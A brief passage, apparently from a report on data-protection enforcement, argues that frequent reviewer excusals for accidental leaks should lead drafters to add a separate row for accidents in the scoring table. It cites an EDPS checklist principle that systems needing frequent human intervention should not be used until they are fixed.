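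The results also have to reach the drafters of the scoring table. If reviewers have excused 300 firms for accidental leaks, the drafters should give accidents their own row so that later firms don't need a reviewer. The EDPS checklist says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in use until someone fixes it.
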